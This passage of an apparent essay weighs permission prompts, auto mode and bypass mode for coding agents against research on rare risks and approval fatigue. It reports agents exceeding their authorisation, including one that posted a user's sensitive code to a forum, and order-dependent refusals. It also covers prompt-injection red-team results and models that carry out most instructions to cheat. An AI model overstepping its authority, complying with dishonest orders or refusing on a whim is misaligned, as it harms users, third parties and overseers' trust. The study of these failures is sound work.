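The developer usually can't see whether a client has agreed, so it may apply one rule to everyone. Consider 100 freelancers with the original figures, some of whose clients have agreed because backups would spare them any loss. A ban on bypass mode loses $3 of value per session for each freelancer whose client has agreed and saves $17 for each of the others, so it raises the total if fewer than 85 of the clients have agreed. But by Hansson's standard, the developer also owes a reason to the freelancers whose clients did agree, and an average benefit is a weak reason when the developer could tell the two groups apart by asking about consent or checking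 for backups.

### Developers who benefit from the limit

Developers may also have a self-interested reason to conclude that their users endanger others. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that reckless agents can expose a developer to legal and reputational damage as well as moral blame. A company that wants fewer lawsuits can say it is restricting agents to protect third parties, because that sounds better than saying it is protecting itself.

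The restriction can be justified even if the developer imposes it out of self-interest. If a court would hold the developer liable for the clients' losses, the developer has a financial reason to prevent them. But it may consider those losses and overlook the users' gains. When prompts cost a user $30 a session and prevent $22 of expected loss, removing them yields a net gain of $8. A developer that would have to pay for a disaster, and earns nothing extra from the time users save, would still keep the prompts.

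Zhang and Xu describe the same problem with platforms. A shop that bans shopping agents may be trying to prevent fraud or to keep customers looking at its advertisements. The platform knows most about its own security, but it has a motive to set standards that its competitors can't meet. Where a platform competes with the agents it judges, Zhang and Xu favour independent auditors under public supervision, with published standards, recorded reasons for each refusal and a right of appeal.

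Users can check whether a developer's limits match the risk. A developer that requires approval prompts to protect a user's clients doesn't have that reason to require them when someone is editing her own holiday photographs. It also can't easily explain why its basic plan forbids an agent to delete databases unattended while a more expensive plan permits it, unless the expensive plan comes with better backups, closer checks or insurance for the people who might lose their data.

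## Experiments on how people judge rare disasters

Whether the freelancer's consent to bypass mode is informed depends partly on how she judges a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing a database. If nobody has told her that figure, she has only her own sessions to go by, and nearly all of them end well. Psychologists have found that people treat a small risk very differently depending on whether they read about it or learn it from experience.

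### Reading the odds and learning them

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, which describes how people choose between gambles. In this theory, people multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight, which is higher than the outcome's probability for unlikely outcomes and lower for likely ones. Researchers infer the weights from people's choices, so someone who "overweights" a risk acts as if it were more probable but may not believe that it is.

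Overweighting would make the freelancer cautious. Suppose she reads the 1 in 10,000 figure and gives it the weight of 1 in 1,000. Her possible loss of $20,000 then counts for $20 a session instead of $2, so she keeps the prompts on even though skipping them would save her $5.

Kahneman and Tversky's participants could read the odds of each gamble. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, compared such decisions from description with decisions from experience, in which people must discover the odds for themselves. They gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa choices between gambles for small amounts of real money. Half the students read the payoffs and probabilities on a screen. The other half saw only two buttons. Each click drew a result at random, and they could click as often as they liked before choosing which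 button to play for money. Each choice went to 25 students in each half. Three of the six choices involved a rare large loss or win:

| Choice (in points) | Took the long shot after reading the odds | Took the long shot after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 for certain, or take a 10% chance of losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| Win 3 for certain, or take a 10% chance of winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| Take a 25% chance of winning 3, or a 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 64% | 12% |

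The students who learnt from experience acted as if rare events hardly mattered. They gambled twice as often as the other students when the rare event was a loss, and much less often when it was a win.

One reason is that the students clicked so little. The median student made about 15 draws, roughly seven per button, and a 10% event fails to appear in seven draws nearly half the time. In the choice with the rare loss, 12 of the 25 students saw the loss less often than its probability implied, and all 12 gambled. Of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected, only 6 (46%) gambled, not far above the 36% among students who read the odds.

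Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that such sampling error explains the whole difference between description and experience. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events more than sampling error can explain. People may also do this because they rely on their latest experiences. In the 2004 experiment, the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, and the first half only 59%. A rare event is seldom among the most recent ones, so even someone with long experience may neglect it.

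The dispute affects what developers should do. If small samples are the only problem, developers can largely solve it by sharing their own statistics with users. If users also rely on their latest sessions, they may read the statistics and still act as if no disaster will happen.

Later research confirms the difference but suggests it is smaller. The difference averaged 36 percentage points across the six choices tested in 2004. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, report a meta-analysis of many studies in which it averaged 18.7 points for choices between a risky and a safe option and 7 points for choices between two risky options. For events with a probability of 5% or less, the average was 13.3 points.

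Hertwig and colleagues counted any event with a probability of up to 20% as rare. Their rarest had a probability of 2.5%, which is 250 times the 1 in 10,000 chance that the freelancer loses her database in one session. The experiments therefore can't measure how much weight she would give to that chance, but they show how easily people can miss a rare event when they rely on their own samples. This problem gets worse as the event gets rarer.

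### Safety devices that people stop using

Yechiam, Erev and Barron (2006) found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. In the late 1990s, most buyers of new cars in Israel paid extra for a radio with a detachable front panel, which drivers could take with them to deter thieves. Within about two weeks, most had stopped detaching it.

Two weeks is far too short to learn much about theft. If thieves took one radio in 1,000 each day, nearly 99% of drivers would lose nothing in that time, even if they never detached the panel. The drivers seem to have bought the device with theft in mind, then responded to what they experienced each day, a small nuisance and no theft. But they may instead have learnt how much of a nuisance detaching the panel was and sensibly decided that the radio wasn't worth the trouble. A user who starts with permission prompts and soon turns them off could be doing either,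 or could be suffering from approval fatigue.

Software updates are closer to agent settings. *The impact of variability and prechoice experience on taking safety measures* (2020) reports experiments on whether people install security updates. Telling participants that automatic updates existed made them update by hand less often, but this effect disappeared with experience. A message that changes behaviour at first may therefore have no influence later.

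According to Hertwig and Wulff, people give a warning more weight when it comes before they start making decisions than when it follows a run of safe experiences. They suggest this is why accidents persist in workplaces full of warning signs, especially where ignoring the signs gets the job done faster. A developer should therefore show the freelancer the odds before her first session in bypass mode, because she is likely to give them less weight after 1,000 clean sessions.

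### Seat belts, one trip at a time

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, asked why so few American motorists wore seat belts when most knew that belts worked. They estimated that one trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. On nearly every trip, therefore, drivers who left the belt off avoided some discomfort and came to no harm, while those who wore it saw no benefit. The freelancer gets the same kind of reward for using bypass mode, saving $5 worth of time in almost every session.

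Slovic and colleagues supported this account with an earlier experiment in which people managed an imaginary farm and could insure it against five hazards. Each hazard had the same expected loss of $495, and each policy cost $500. Only 33% of players insured against a 1 in 500 chance of losing $247,500, which would have meant losing the farm. But 73% insured against a 1 in 4 chance of losing $1,980.

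This result fits badly with prospect theory, because players who overweighted small probabilities should have been most eager to insure against the rarest hazard. Slovic and colleagues suggest that people can't worry about everything, so they ignore dangers whose probability seems close to zero. If so, a user who reads "1 in 10,000" may overweight the risk or ignore it, and the developer can't tell in advance which.

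To remedy this, they proposed stating the risk over a longer period. An average American made about 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 in fifty years. Over that many trips, the chance of a fatal accident was about 1% and the chance of at least one disabling injury was about 33%.

They tried this on 79 people, mostly students, who answered an advertisement in the University of Oregon's newspaper. One group read the odds for a single trip, and the other read the odds for a lifetime of 40,000 trips. About 10% of the single-trip group (4 of 41 people) expected to change how often they wore a seat belt, while 39% of the lifetime group expected to wear one more often. Compulsory protection, such as seat belts or air bags, had the support of 54% of the single-trip group and 78% of the lifetime group.

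These results probably overstate the effect of the numbers. The single-trip group also read that belts were "just not necessary", while the lifetime group read that they were "quite important", so part of the difference may come from these opinions. Slovic and colleagues measured people's intentions, not their later behavior, and admitted that safe trips might gradually weaken those intentions.

Lifetime odds can also mislead if they add up the risk but not the time saved by taking it. If fastening a seat belt takes five seconds, doing so on 40,000 trips takes about 56 hours. Most people would gladly spend that time to reduce a one in three chance of a disabling injury, but it still belongs in the comparison. A fair notice to the freelancer would state that a year of bypass mode carries an 18% chance of losing the database and saves her about $10,000 worth of time. Over five years, the chance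 rises to 63% and the saving to $50,000. If she saw only the percentages, she might turn down an arrangement that would leave her better off on average.

### What a clean record proves

Even if the freelancer has run 1,000 sessions without an accident, she still needs the developer's statistics. At the true rate, the chance of such a record is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%, and many users with a much higher risk would have the same record.

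Her 1,000 clean sessions prove little about the risk. If the chance of disaster per session is p, the probability of 1,000 clean sessions in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is about 0.003, so at 95% confidence her record rules out only rates above about 3 in 1,000, which is 30 times the true rate. For any long clean record, the 95% limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of sessions.

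| Clean sessions in a row | Time this takes her | Chance of this record at the true rate | Highest rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 months | 90% | 1 in 330 |
| 2,000 | 1 year | 82% | 1 in 670 |
| 12,000 | 6 years | 30% | 1 in 4,000 |

If the rate were 3 in 1,000, she could expect six disasters in a year, and bypass mode would lose her a net $55 per session. At the true rate, she gains $3 per session. Her record after six months is compatible with both rates, so she can't use it to rule out the higher one, though she may have other reasons to doubt it, such as her colleagues' experience.

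The last row of the table matters most to her, because bypass mode breaks even for her at a rate of 1 in 4,000. She would need six clean years to show from her own record alone that the mode is worth using. Counting her clients' losses lowers the break-even rate to 1 in 44,000, so she would need about 132,000 clean sessions, or 66 years.

Hertwig and Wulff make a similar calculation for doctors. If a vaccine causes seizures in 2 of every 10,000 children, a doctor would have to give 3,466 injections to have an even chance of seeing a seizure. The freelancer would need about 6,900 sessions, or nearly three and a half years, for an even chance of seeing her first disaster.

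People who have never seen a disaster can still allow for one. Laplace's rule of succession, which Hertwig and Wulff use to illustrate the beliefs of people living near Vesuvius, puts the chance of a first disaster in the next session at 1/(n + 2) after n safe sessions. After 1,000 safe sessions, that is about 1 in 1,000, ten times the true rate. If the freelancer followed this rule, she would expect to lose $20 a session, so she would turn the prompts on. The rule starts by assuming that every possible rate is equally likely, which is implausible for commercial software, but it doesn't treat a disaster as impossible just because none has happened yet.

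### Better information first

A user who infers from an agent's clean record that the risk is negligible is wrong about a fact, so Feinberg's soft paternalism allows a developer to correct her. Her mistake is a weaker reason to deny her access to bypass mode, because she may want it just as much once she knows the odds.

Developers can also use simulations to let users experience the odds. Hertwig and Wulff describe a study in which students at a German university divided $100 between a safe fund and a risky one. Some read a description of the expected return, while others used a tool that drew possible returns one at a time. The students who used the tool estimated the probability of a loss more accurately and put more money into the risky fund. A developer could let the freelancer simulate a year of bypass mode in a few seconds and repeat the simulation. About two in eleven simulated years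 would end with a lost database. Some users would probably become more willing to take the risk, and a developer who wants them to choose well should accept that result.

Hertwig and Wulff cite an analysis of 14 well-known anomalies in how people choose. A few rounds of choices with feedback eliminated or reversed most of them, even when people could still read the full odds. This supports Conly's doubt that telling people the facts will correct their behaviour.

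One answer is a safeguard that doesn't depend on the user's attention. Slovic and colleagues thought that if motorists' improved sense of the odds didn't last, enforced belt laws or passive devices such as air bags might be the only way to protect most of them. The closest equivalent for an agent is probably an automatic backup before any destructive command. It would protect her database and still let her work without prompts. If it used little time and storage, few users would have reason to decline it.

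Penalizing risky choices requires more care. In *Reliance on small samples and the value of taxing reckless behaviors*, Yakobi, Cohen and colleagues (2020) gave people repeated choices among one safe option and two risky ones, and taxed the more attractive risky option. The safe option had the best average return. A moderate tax made people safer, but a high one made them less safe, plausibly because it pushed some of them to the other risky option. If a developer puts long delays in front of bypass mode, users may likewise keep the permission prompts on and approve everything without reading it, or move to an agent with weaker safeguards.

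### Telling an error from a preference

A user may choose a bold setting because of what they value rather than because they misjudge the odds. In the 2004 experiment, 36% of the students who read the odds still risked losing 32 points to avoid a certain loss of 3. The gamble was worse by only 0.2 points on average, or less than half a cent, so calling that choice irrational would be odd. Slovic and colleagues likewise saw "an element of rationality" in drivers who ignored a tiny risk on each trip.

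The experiments can still show that error affects a group's choices. The students who read the odds and those who sampled them faced the same gambles, and neither half had an obvious reason to care more about money or excitement, so values can't easily explain why twice as many in one half took the gamble with the rare loss. A general taste for risk can't explain it either, since the same half avoided the gambles with rare wins. But nobody can tell from these totals which students would have gambled anyway.

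A developer can check whether a particular user understands the risk by asking her to estimate the chance of a disaster in a year. If she says 20%, she probably does. If she says one in a million, she doesn't, and the developer can show her its own estimate and ask whether she still wants bypass mode. If she then turns the prompts on, her earlier choice was probably based on a mistake. If she keeps bypass mode after seeing the risk both per session and per year, the developer has good evidence that she prefers it.

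Her answer will be harder to interpret if it depends on which figure she sees. Both figures are correct, so we can't infer her true preference from her answer to one alone. Slovic and colleagues eventually showed both arguments to both groups, and 80% found the lifetime argument for belts more convincing. A developer can show a user both figures, with the time she saves beside each, and go by what she chooses then.

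Her behaviour over time also gives some evidence. Hertwig and Wulff describe young drivers who took fewer risks for at least two months after a severe collision, then noticeably more in the third month. If the freelancer turns prompts on after each accident and off again after a few quiet weeks, she is reacting to her recent luck. This doesn't prove she is making a mistake, because an accident can teach her something new, such as how long it takes to rebuild a database.

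Some errors about the disaster rate don't change a user's choice. If she is risk neutral and only her own money is at stake, she could believe the rate is one in a million, be wrong by a factor of 100, and still make the same choice, because both rates are below her break-even point. The developer should still tell her the right figure, but her mistake can justify an override only if correcting it would probably change her mind.

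### Developers misjudge rare events too

A developer's engineers also learn from experience. If disasters occur at the freelancer's rate, an engineer who has watched 500 test sessions has a 95% chance of having seen none, and may be as complacent as the freelancer. Hertwig and Wulff expect the same complacency in doctors who trust their own clinical experience over published statistics.

A company's advantage comes from pooling its users' records. In a million sessions at her rate, it could expect about 100 disasters, usually between 80 and 120. With only 10,000 sessions, it would have a 37% chance of seeing none. It can lose this advantage when it releases a new model, since the old records may no longer apply. The company also couldn't use the average from earlier months to foresee a faulty update that makes thousands of agents fail on the same day.

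Developers can also be too cautious. Hertwig and Wulff describe a "hot-stove effect", named after a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids even cold ones. A company whose agent once made a notorious deletion may keep restricting it long after fixing the fault. Slovic and colleagues noticed something similar in fears of nuclear power, which most people knew only through news reports of breakdowns, not through the many days when plants ran safely. Staff who handle complaints about agents see a similarly distorted sample, because users don't write in when an agent leaves their data intact.

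Even an accurate average can be wrong for a particular user. Suppose one session in ten gives the agent access to a production database, and all the disasters happen in those sessions. If the average rate is 1 in 100,000, the rate in sessions like the freelancer's is 1 in 10,000. A developer that showed every user the average would understate her risk tenfold and exaggerate the risk for a hobbyist whose agent can't reach a production database.

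## Experiments on users and agents

The freelancer's figures so far are based on the assumption that permission prompts work. Her agent asks before it destroys the database, and she reads the request and refuses. If she approved the request without reading it, compulsory prompts would cost her $5 a session without protecting anyone. Researchers have tested how well people judge such requests, and whether agents keep to the limits and attitude to risk that a user has chosen.

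### A dangerous command among routine ones

For a study published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and had them work with a programming agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what.

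Testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Approval fatigue could explain the decline, but people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and they may have been careless from the start. Either way, fatigue explains only part of the failure, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

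Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. The rest of the comparison follows from these numbers:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Combining the two by asking the user about every command that auto mode allows would have raised the number of blocked commands in this study only from 937 to 943. Testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, probably because commands that get past an automated check also tend to look harmless to people.

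The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could matter. The freelancer has a $20,000 database to protect, so she has more reason to read what she approves. But real work also brings deadlines. One software practitioner interviewed in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) admitted to approving many requests with little thought when "in a rush to deliver something", and another described almost giving up review under pressure to deliver. A third had become more careful after reading "horror stories" about agents.

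Auto mode's 89% also needs some caution, because Anthropic sells the product and compared the two only on dangerous commands. The study therefore doesn't show how often auto mode blocks harmless commands, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice seems at odds with the testers' results, but carefully examining one change to a live database is a different task from clicking through a fiftieth prompt.

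Outside companies have tested auto mode against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Auto mode missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, and an average of 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% succeeded with automatic review and 19.03% with Full Access.

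The tests left out the safeguards in each company's own browser tools, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. Even so, when there were no prompts, attacks succeeded about 200 times as often against one company's agent as against the other's. A developer can't use a competitor's accidents or test results to judge how dangerous its own bypass mode is.

### People who write their own rules

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 Americans who don't work in the software industry. Each supervised the same agent through a simulated day of email, an airport trip and some tidying up afterwards. The agent proposed 18 actions, described in plain language rather than the technical commands the testers faced. The day's tasks required 11 of them. The other 7 were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for,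 such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading bank transactions or announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, an automated reviewer let 8 actions through and referred the other 10 to the participant. The third group set four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

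Rules might seem the best protection, since people make them calmly and in advance. In fact, they protected people least.

| | Approving every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the system asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between rules and automated review was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan had recruited some of the third group later than the others, but the result was similar without these late recruits.

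The main problem was that 114 of the 140 rules were "ask" rules, which left the decision to a later prompt. Participants received 199 requests to approve overreaching actions and granted 133 of them. In total, 148 overreaching actions ran, and only the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. For private information, a "never" rule would have stopped two overreaching actions and no useful ones, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

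It isn't clear why people with rules approved so much more. The comparison of approval rates is slightly biased against them, because those who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, so the answers came from more permissive people. This can't fully explain the difference, because even counting everything that "never" rules blocked, about 60% of the overreaching actions ran in this group, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve each action. Perhaps writing rules made some participants feel that they had already taken care of safety. People in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so developers can't treat that feeling as evidence that users are protected.

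Approving overreach isn't always a mistake. Among participants who were asked to approve each action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, and many were probably glad it offered. A developer that blocked every such call would frustrate people without making them safer. Other approvals are harder to defend. Before the simulated day, participants said how they wanted the agent to handle some of the same actions. When people in the rules group were later prompted about an overreaching action they had marked "never", they approved it in 24 of 56 cases.

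The rules may also have been too crude. Someone who wants her agent to answer colleagues but never post in public can't express that with one rule for all outgoing messages, so "ask" is a sensible choice. Li and colleagues tested their ConLeash program, which offered permissions limited to a particular folder or recipient, on 16 people. Participants granted these lasting permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted permissions for a whole tool, and 15 of the 16 preferred ConLeash. The study was small and didn't measure how much harm the permissions prevented, but it suggests that people will decide in advance if the options are narrow enough.

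### Why the two studies disagree

Anthropic's testers stopped 14% of dangerous commands, while Yan's participants stopped about 60% of overreach when they had to approve every action. The results for automated review also appear to conflict. Auto mode stopped more than six times as many dangerous commands as Anthropic's testers did, but automated review protected Yan's participants no better than reviewing every action themselves.

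The two studies disagree about automated review mostly because they differ in who made the final decision. Yan's automated reviewer could allow an action or refer it to the participant, but it could not block one. It referred all 7 overreaching actions, and participants then approved 46% of what it had flagged. Auto mode blocked the commands itself. In both studies the software was better than people at detecting problems, though Yan's seven scripted actions are a very small test.

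Yan's participants may have done better than Anthropic's testers because they read plain descriptions, such as "post publicly that the user is traveling," instead of shell commands. They also judged only 18 actions, 7 of which were overreach, so they were often reminded that the agent might do something unwanted. Each tester, by contrast, saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones.

The freelancer's situation is closer to the testers'. She is a programmer reading technical commands, and the dangerous one appears in only 1 of her 10,000 sessions. The experiments on rare events suggest that her attention will have drifted long before then.

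A developer that wants a block to protect people should therefore think carefully before letting them lift it with a click. Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval after three automatic blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and from then on its protection depends on the user's attention. In bypass mode, it still asks before deleting certain critical folders. Users in that mode see hardly any other prompts, so this one may stand out, although even fresh testers missed most dangerous commands.

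### Agents that exceed their authority

Users can also set limits in ordinary language. Someone who asks an agent to suggest which emails to delete reasonably expects it not to delete any. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) at Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina tested how well agents respect such limits. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its authorization and developed them into 286 tasks.

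In one task, a user asks for help with a compilation error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent can post there from her account, but she hasn't asked it to. In one run, it published sensitive code in a forum reply and then gave her the correct fix. A test that measured only whether the agent solved the problem would have counted this run as a success.

The researchers ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three software frameworks. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for a combination that used GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one that used GLM 5.3.

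Each task contained a temptation modelled on a real failure, so these rates don't describe everyday work. The true rate within the tasks may be higher than 19.2%, because the researchers counted only the oversteps they had defined beforehand. Runs were limited to five minutes, so the experiment didn't test what happens over a long job.

Some oversteps do no tangible damage, such as archiving emails the user would have archived anyway. Tasks of this kind made up 36.6% of the cases, so agents took an unauthorised and directly harmful action in about 12% of all runs. On matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the action would do direct harm and in 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference small enough to be chance.

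Agents overstepped at nearly the same rate with low reasoning effort (19.3%) as with high effort (19.1%). They overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when an attacker had planted malicious instructions (17.6%), so much of the overstepping would continue even if attackers were stopped.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. The researchers didn't assign agents to ask or not to ask, so the agents that asked may have been more careful to begin with. The simulated user was also unusually firm, refusing every proposal that went beyond her instructions. Yan's participants approved between 40% and 67% of overreach when asked. A real user's approval gives the agent permission to overreach but may not make her data any safer.

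These results affect what should count as an override. If a user tells her agent not to delete anything and the software blocks a deletion, the developer is enforcing the user's decision. The same may be true in bypass mode. When the freelancer asks her agent to fix a failing test, she hasn't told it to wipe the database, and turning off prompts doesn't change that. A block on wiping databases overrides her only if she has declined that block.

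### Whether an agent carries out a risk setting

A user who wants an agent to take more risks has to tell it how much risk to take. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested how well people can do this. In their experiment, 267 Americans chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an agent, Claude Opus 4.5, that would make similar choices for them, with real money at stake. Afterwards they made 13 new choices themselves, which Ellis and Huang compared with the agent's.

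| What the agent knew about the person | Choices it matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Her first 13 choices | 74% |

Written instructions improved the agent's accuracy by only six points. Two of a person's earlier choices could improve it as much as everything the person had written, if those choices came from the more revealing questions.

Some of the remaining error probably arose because people don't always choose consistently. A standard economic model fitted to each person's choices reached 75% accuracy, hardly better than the agent. But people's wording also lost some information. When Claude wrote the instructions from a person's choices, the agent's accuracy rose to 73%.

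Participants were poor judges of which method suited them. When one method was better, 56% picked it, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. When a person's instructions conflicted with their earlier choices, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time. Two agents with the same information about a user could therefore respond quite differently to her request for boldness.

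A developer could add a few sample decisions to a risk setting. If the freelancer asks for a bolder agent, the developer could show her a case in which the agent skips a ten-minute backup and ask whether she would want that. If her answers are much more cautious than her instructions, the developer has a reason to check what she meant before acting on her instructions.

A risk setting can also cause plain mistakes. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) describes models bidding in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, whatever your attitude to risk. Models told to be risk averse bid too little, and their average shortfall grew from 2.67 to 4.71. Telling Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek risk made it bid 8.40 too much on average, though other models reacted less. A user who asks for boldness wants the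 agent to accept worthwhile risks, not to overpay. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small model from 2024, and current models may do better.

Developers can set a model's risk attitude more precisely than users can. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning (further training to adjust a model's weights) made models' choices closely match preset levels of risk tolerance. A reliable risk setting may therefore be possible, but the developer would have to build it. The developer should also test the setting on the agent's choices and not just ask the agent how cautious it is. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), the preferences researchers inferred from models' choices described the models' actions substantially better than the preferences the models stated.

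### The attitudes that models start with

When the user's instructions are vague, the model follows its own tendencies. Mikaelson and colleagues found that newer models are mostly closer to risk neutrality. They tested models on a gamble that pays 10 tokens on average, and counted a model as neutral if it was indifferent between the gamble and 9.49 guaranteed tokens. OpenAI's models had moved most of the way to that value by GPT-5.1, which was indifferent at 9.29.

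Older models could usually work out the average payoff too, but they more often rejected the option with the higher average because of details in the scenario. Newer models are more likely to choose by the average alone. Among GPT models' answers that chose the higher average, the share that didn't engage with the scenario at all rose from 35% to 93%.

Claude Opus 5 is the main exception. It was strongly risk averse in 6 of 13 realistic scenarios. In one, it managed a teachers' pension fund and turned down an investment with a higher average return because a bad decade could leave pensions short and the teachers had not agreed to the risk. GLM-5.2 also became more cautious than its predecessor. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found that every model it tested was risk averse, but it tested them on investment portfolios. Mikaelson and colleagues found that even GPT-5.6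 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which are otherwise nearly neutral, became cautious when choosing an investment. So a model's attitude to risk in one field may be a poor guide to its attitude in another.

Some models also change their behaviour according to who will receive the payoff:

| Model | Guaranteed tokens it accepts for itself | Guaranteed tokens it accepts for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 |
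| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 |

A lower number means more caution. The first three models give up a good deal of average payoff to protect a person from a bad result, roughly as Buchak would recommend when the person's attitude to risk is unknown. GPT-5.6 Sol does not make this trade. Neither tendency is right for every user, and someone who chose a model only by price or speed probably doesn't know which tendency it has.

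The models also became more cautious as the stakes rose. When the average payoff of a gamble increased from $10 to $10 million, the share of it that Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up for certainty rose from about 5% to about 15%. For Claude Sonnet 5, it rose from 10% to 24%. A user who tries out an agent with small sums may therefore find it more cautious when she trusts it with large ones. This is safer than finding it less cautious, but it still differs from the behavior she tested.

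Claude Opus 5.5's refusals to choose depended on details that shouldn't matter. In a scenario about its own autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first in the question and 1% of the time when the safe option came first. If an agent does this while working for a user, the effect will be something like an override that neither the user nor the developer chose.

All these results come from choices between a guaranteed amount and an even-odds gamble. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that such choices may not predict how agents behave in realistic work.

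### Delegation and dishonesty

The experiments so far have concerned mistakes, but a user may also want an agent to do something that benefits her and harms others, and she may find it easier to ask the agent to do this than to do it herself. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned 1 cent for each point they reported, so they could make money by lying.

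In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine report them. Some gave the machine an exact rule for each number, some chose a set of example reports for it to learn from, and some set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| Through exact rules | about 75% |
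| Through example data | about 50% |
| Through the dial | about 15% |

The researchers counted anyone who moved the dial even one notch from accuracy as at least partly dishonest, which makes the last figure look more dramatic. But the pattern held when they measured how much people inflated their results. Köbis and colleagues think the dial makes cheating easier because people can profit from a lie without having to state it or see themselves as liars.

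A risk setting labelled from "cautious" to "bold" is much like this, because the freelancer can pick "bold" without having to say that her agent may put a client's records at risk. The analogy is imperfect, since moving the dial in the game nearly guaranteed false reports, while bypass mode only creates a small chance of harm. Her choice may also be innocent. But a developer could reduce the temptation, and still leave her free to choose, by labelling the setting with its consequences, for example "may change or delete clients' data without asking".

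The researchers also asked people to write instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as when they set exact rules. In the die game, they didn't clearly ask for more cheating from machines than from human assistants. Human assistants carried out only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, even though they lost money by refusing. Language models carried out about 95% in the die game and 60% in a second game, in which participants could hide income from a 35% tax. Cheating in the second game had a clear victim, because the tax went to the Red Cross.

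A client might once have relied on a human assistant to balk at a reckless order. An agent that complies with almost any order doesn't provide that protection, so limits built into the software have to provide more of it.

The models in these experiments, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, are old, so their compliance rates may not match those of current agents. The findings on guardrails are more likely to still apply. General reminders about fairness and integrity had little effect on most models in the die game. An explicit ban on misreporting the die, added at the end of the user's instructions, worked best. If that holds for other tasks, a developer will protect clients better by banning a specific action, such as deleting a production database without a backup, than by telling its agent to behave responsibly. A specific ban also restricts users less.

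### Prompts and automatic checks for the freelancer

The results change the freelancer's calculation considerably. Suppose prompts and auto mode would stop the same share of her disasters as they did of dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. Bypass mode would still destroy the database in one of every 10,000 sessions.

| Mode | Share of disasters it stops | Expected loss it prevents per session | Chance of losing the database in a year |
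|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass mode | 0% | $0 | 18% |
| Permission prompts | 13.6% | $2.99 | 16% |
| Auto mode | 89% | $19.58 | 2% |

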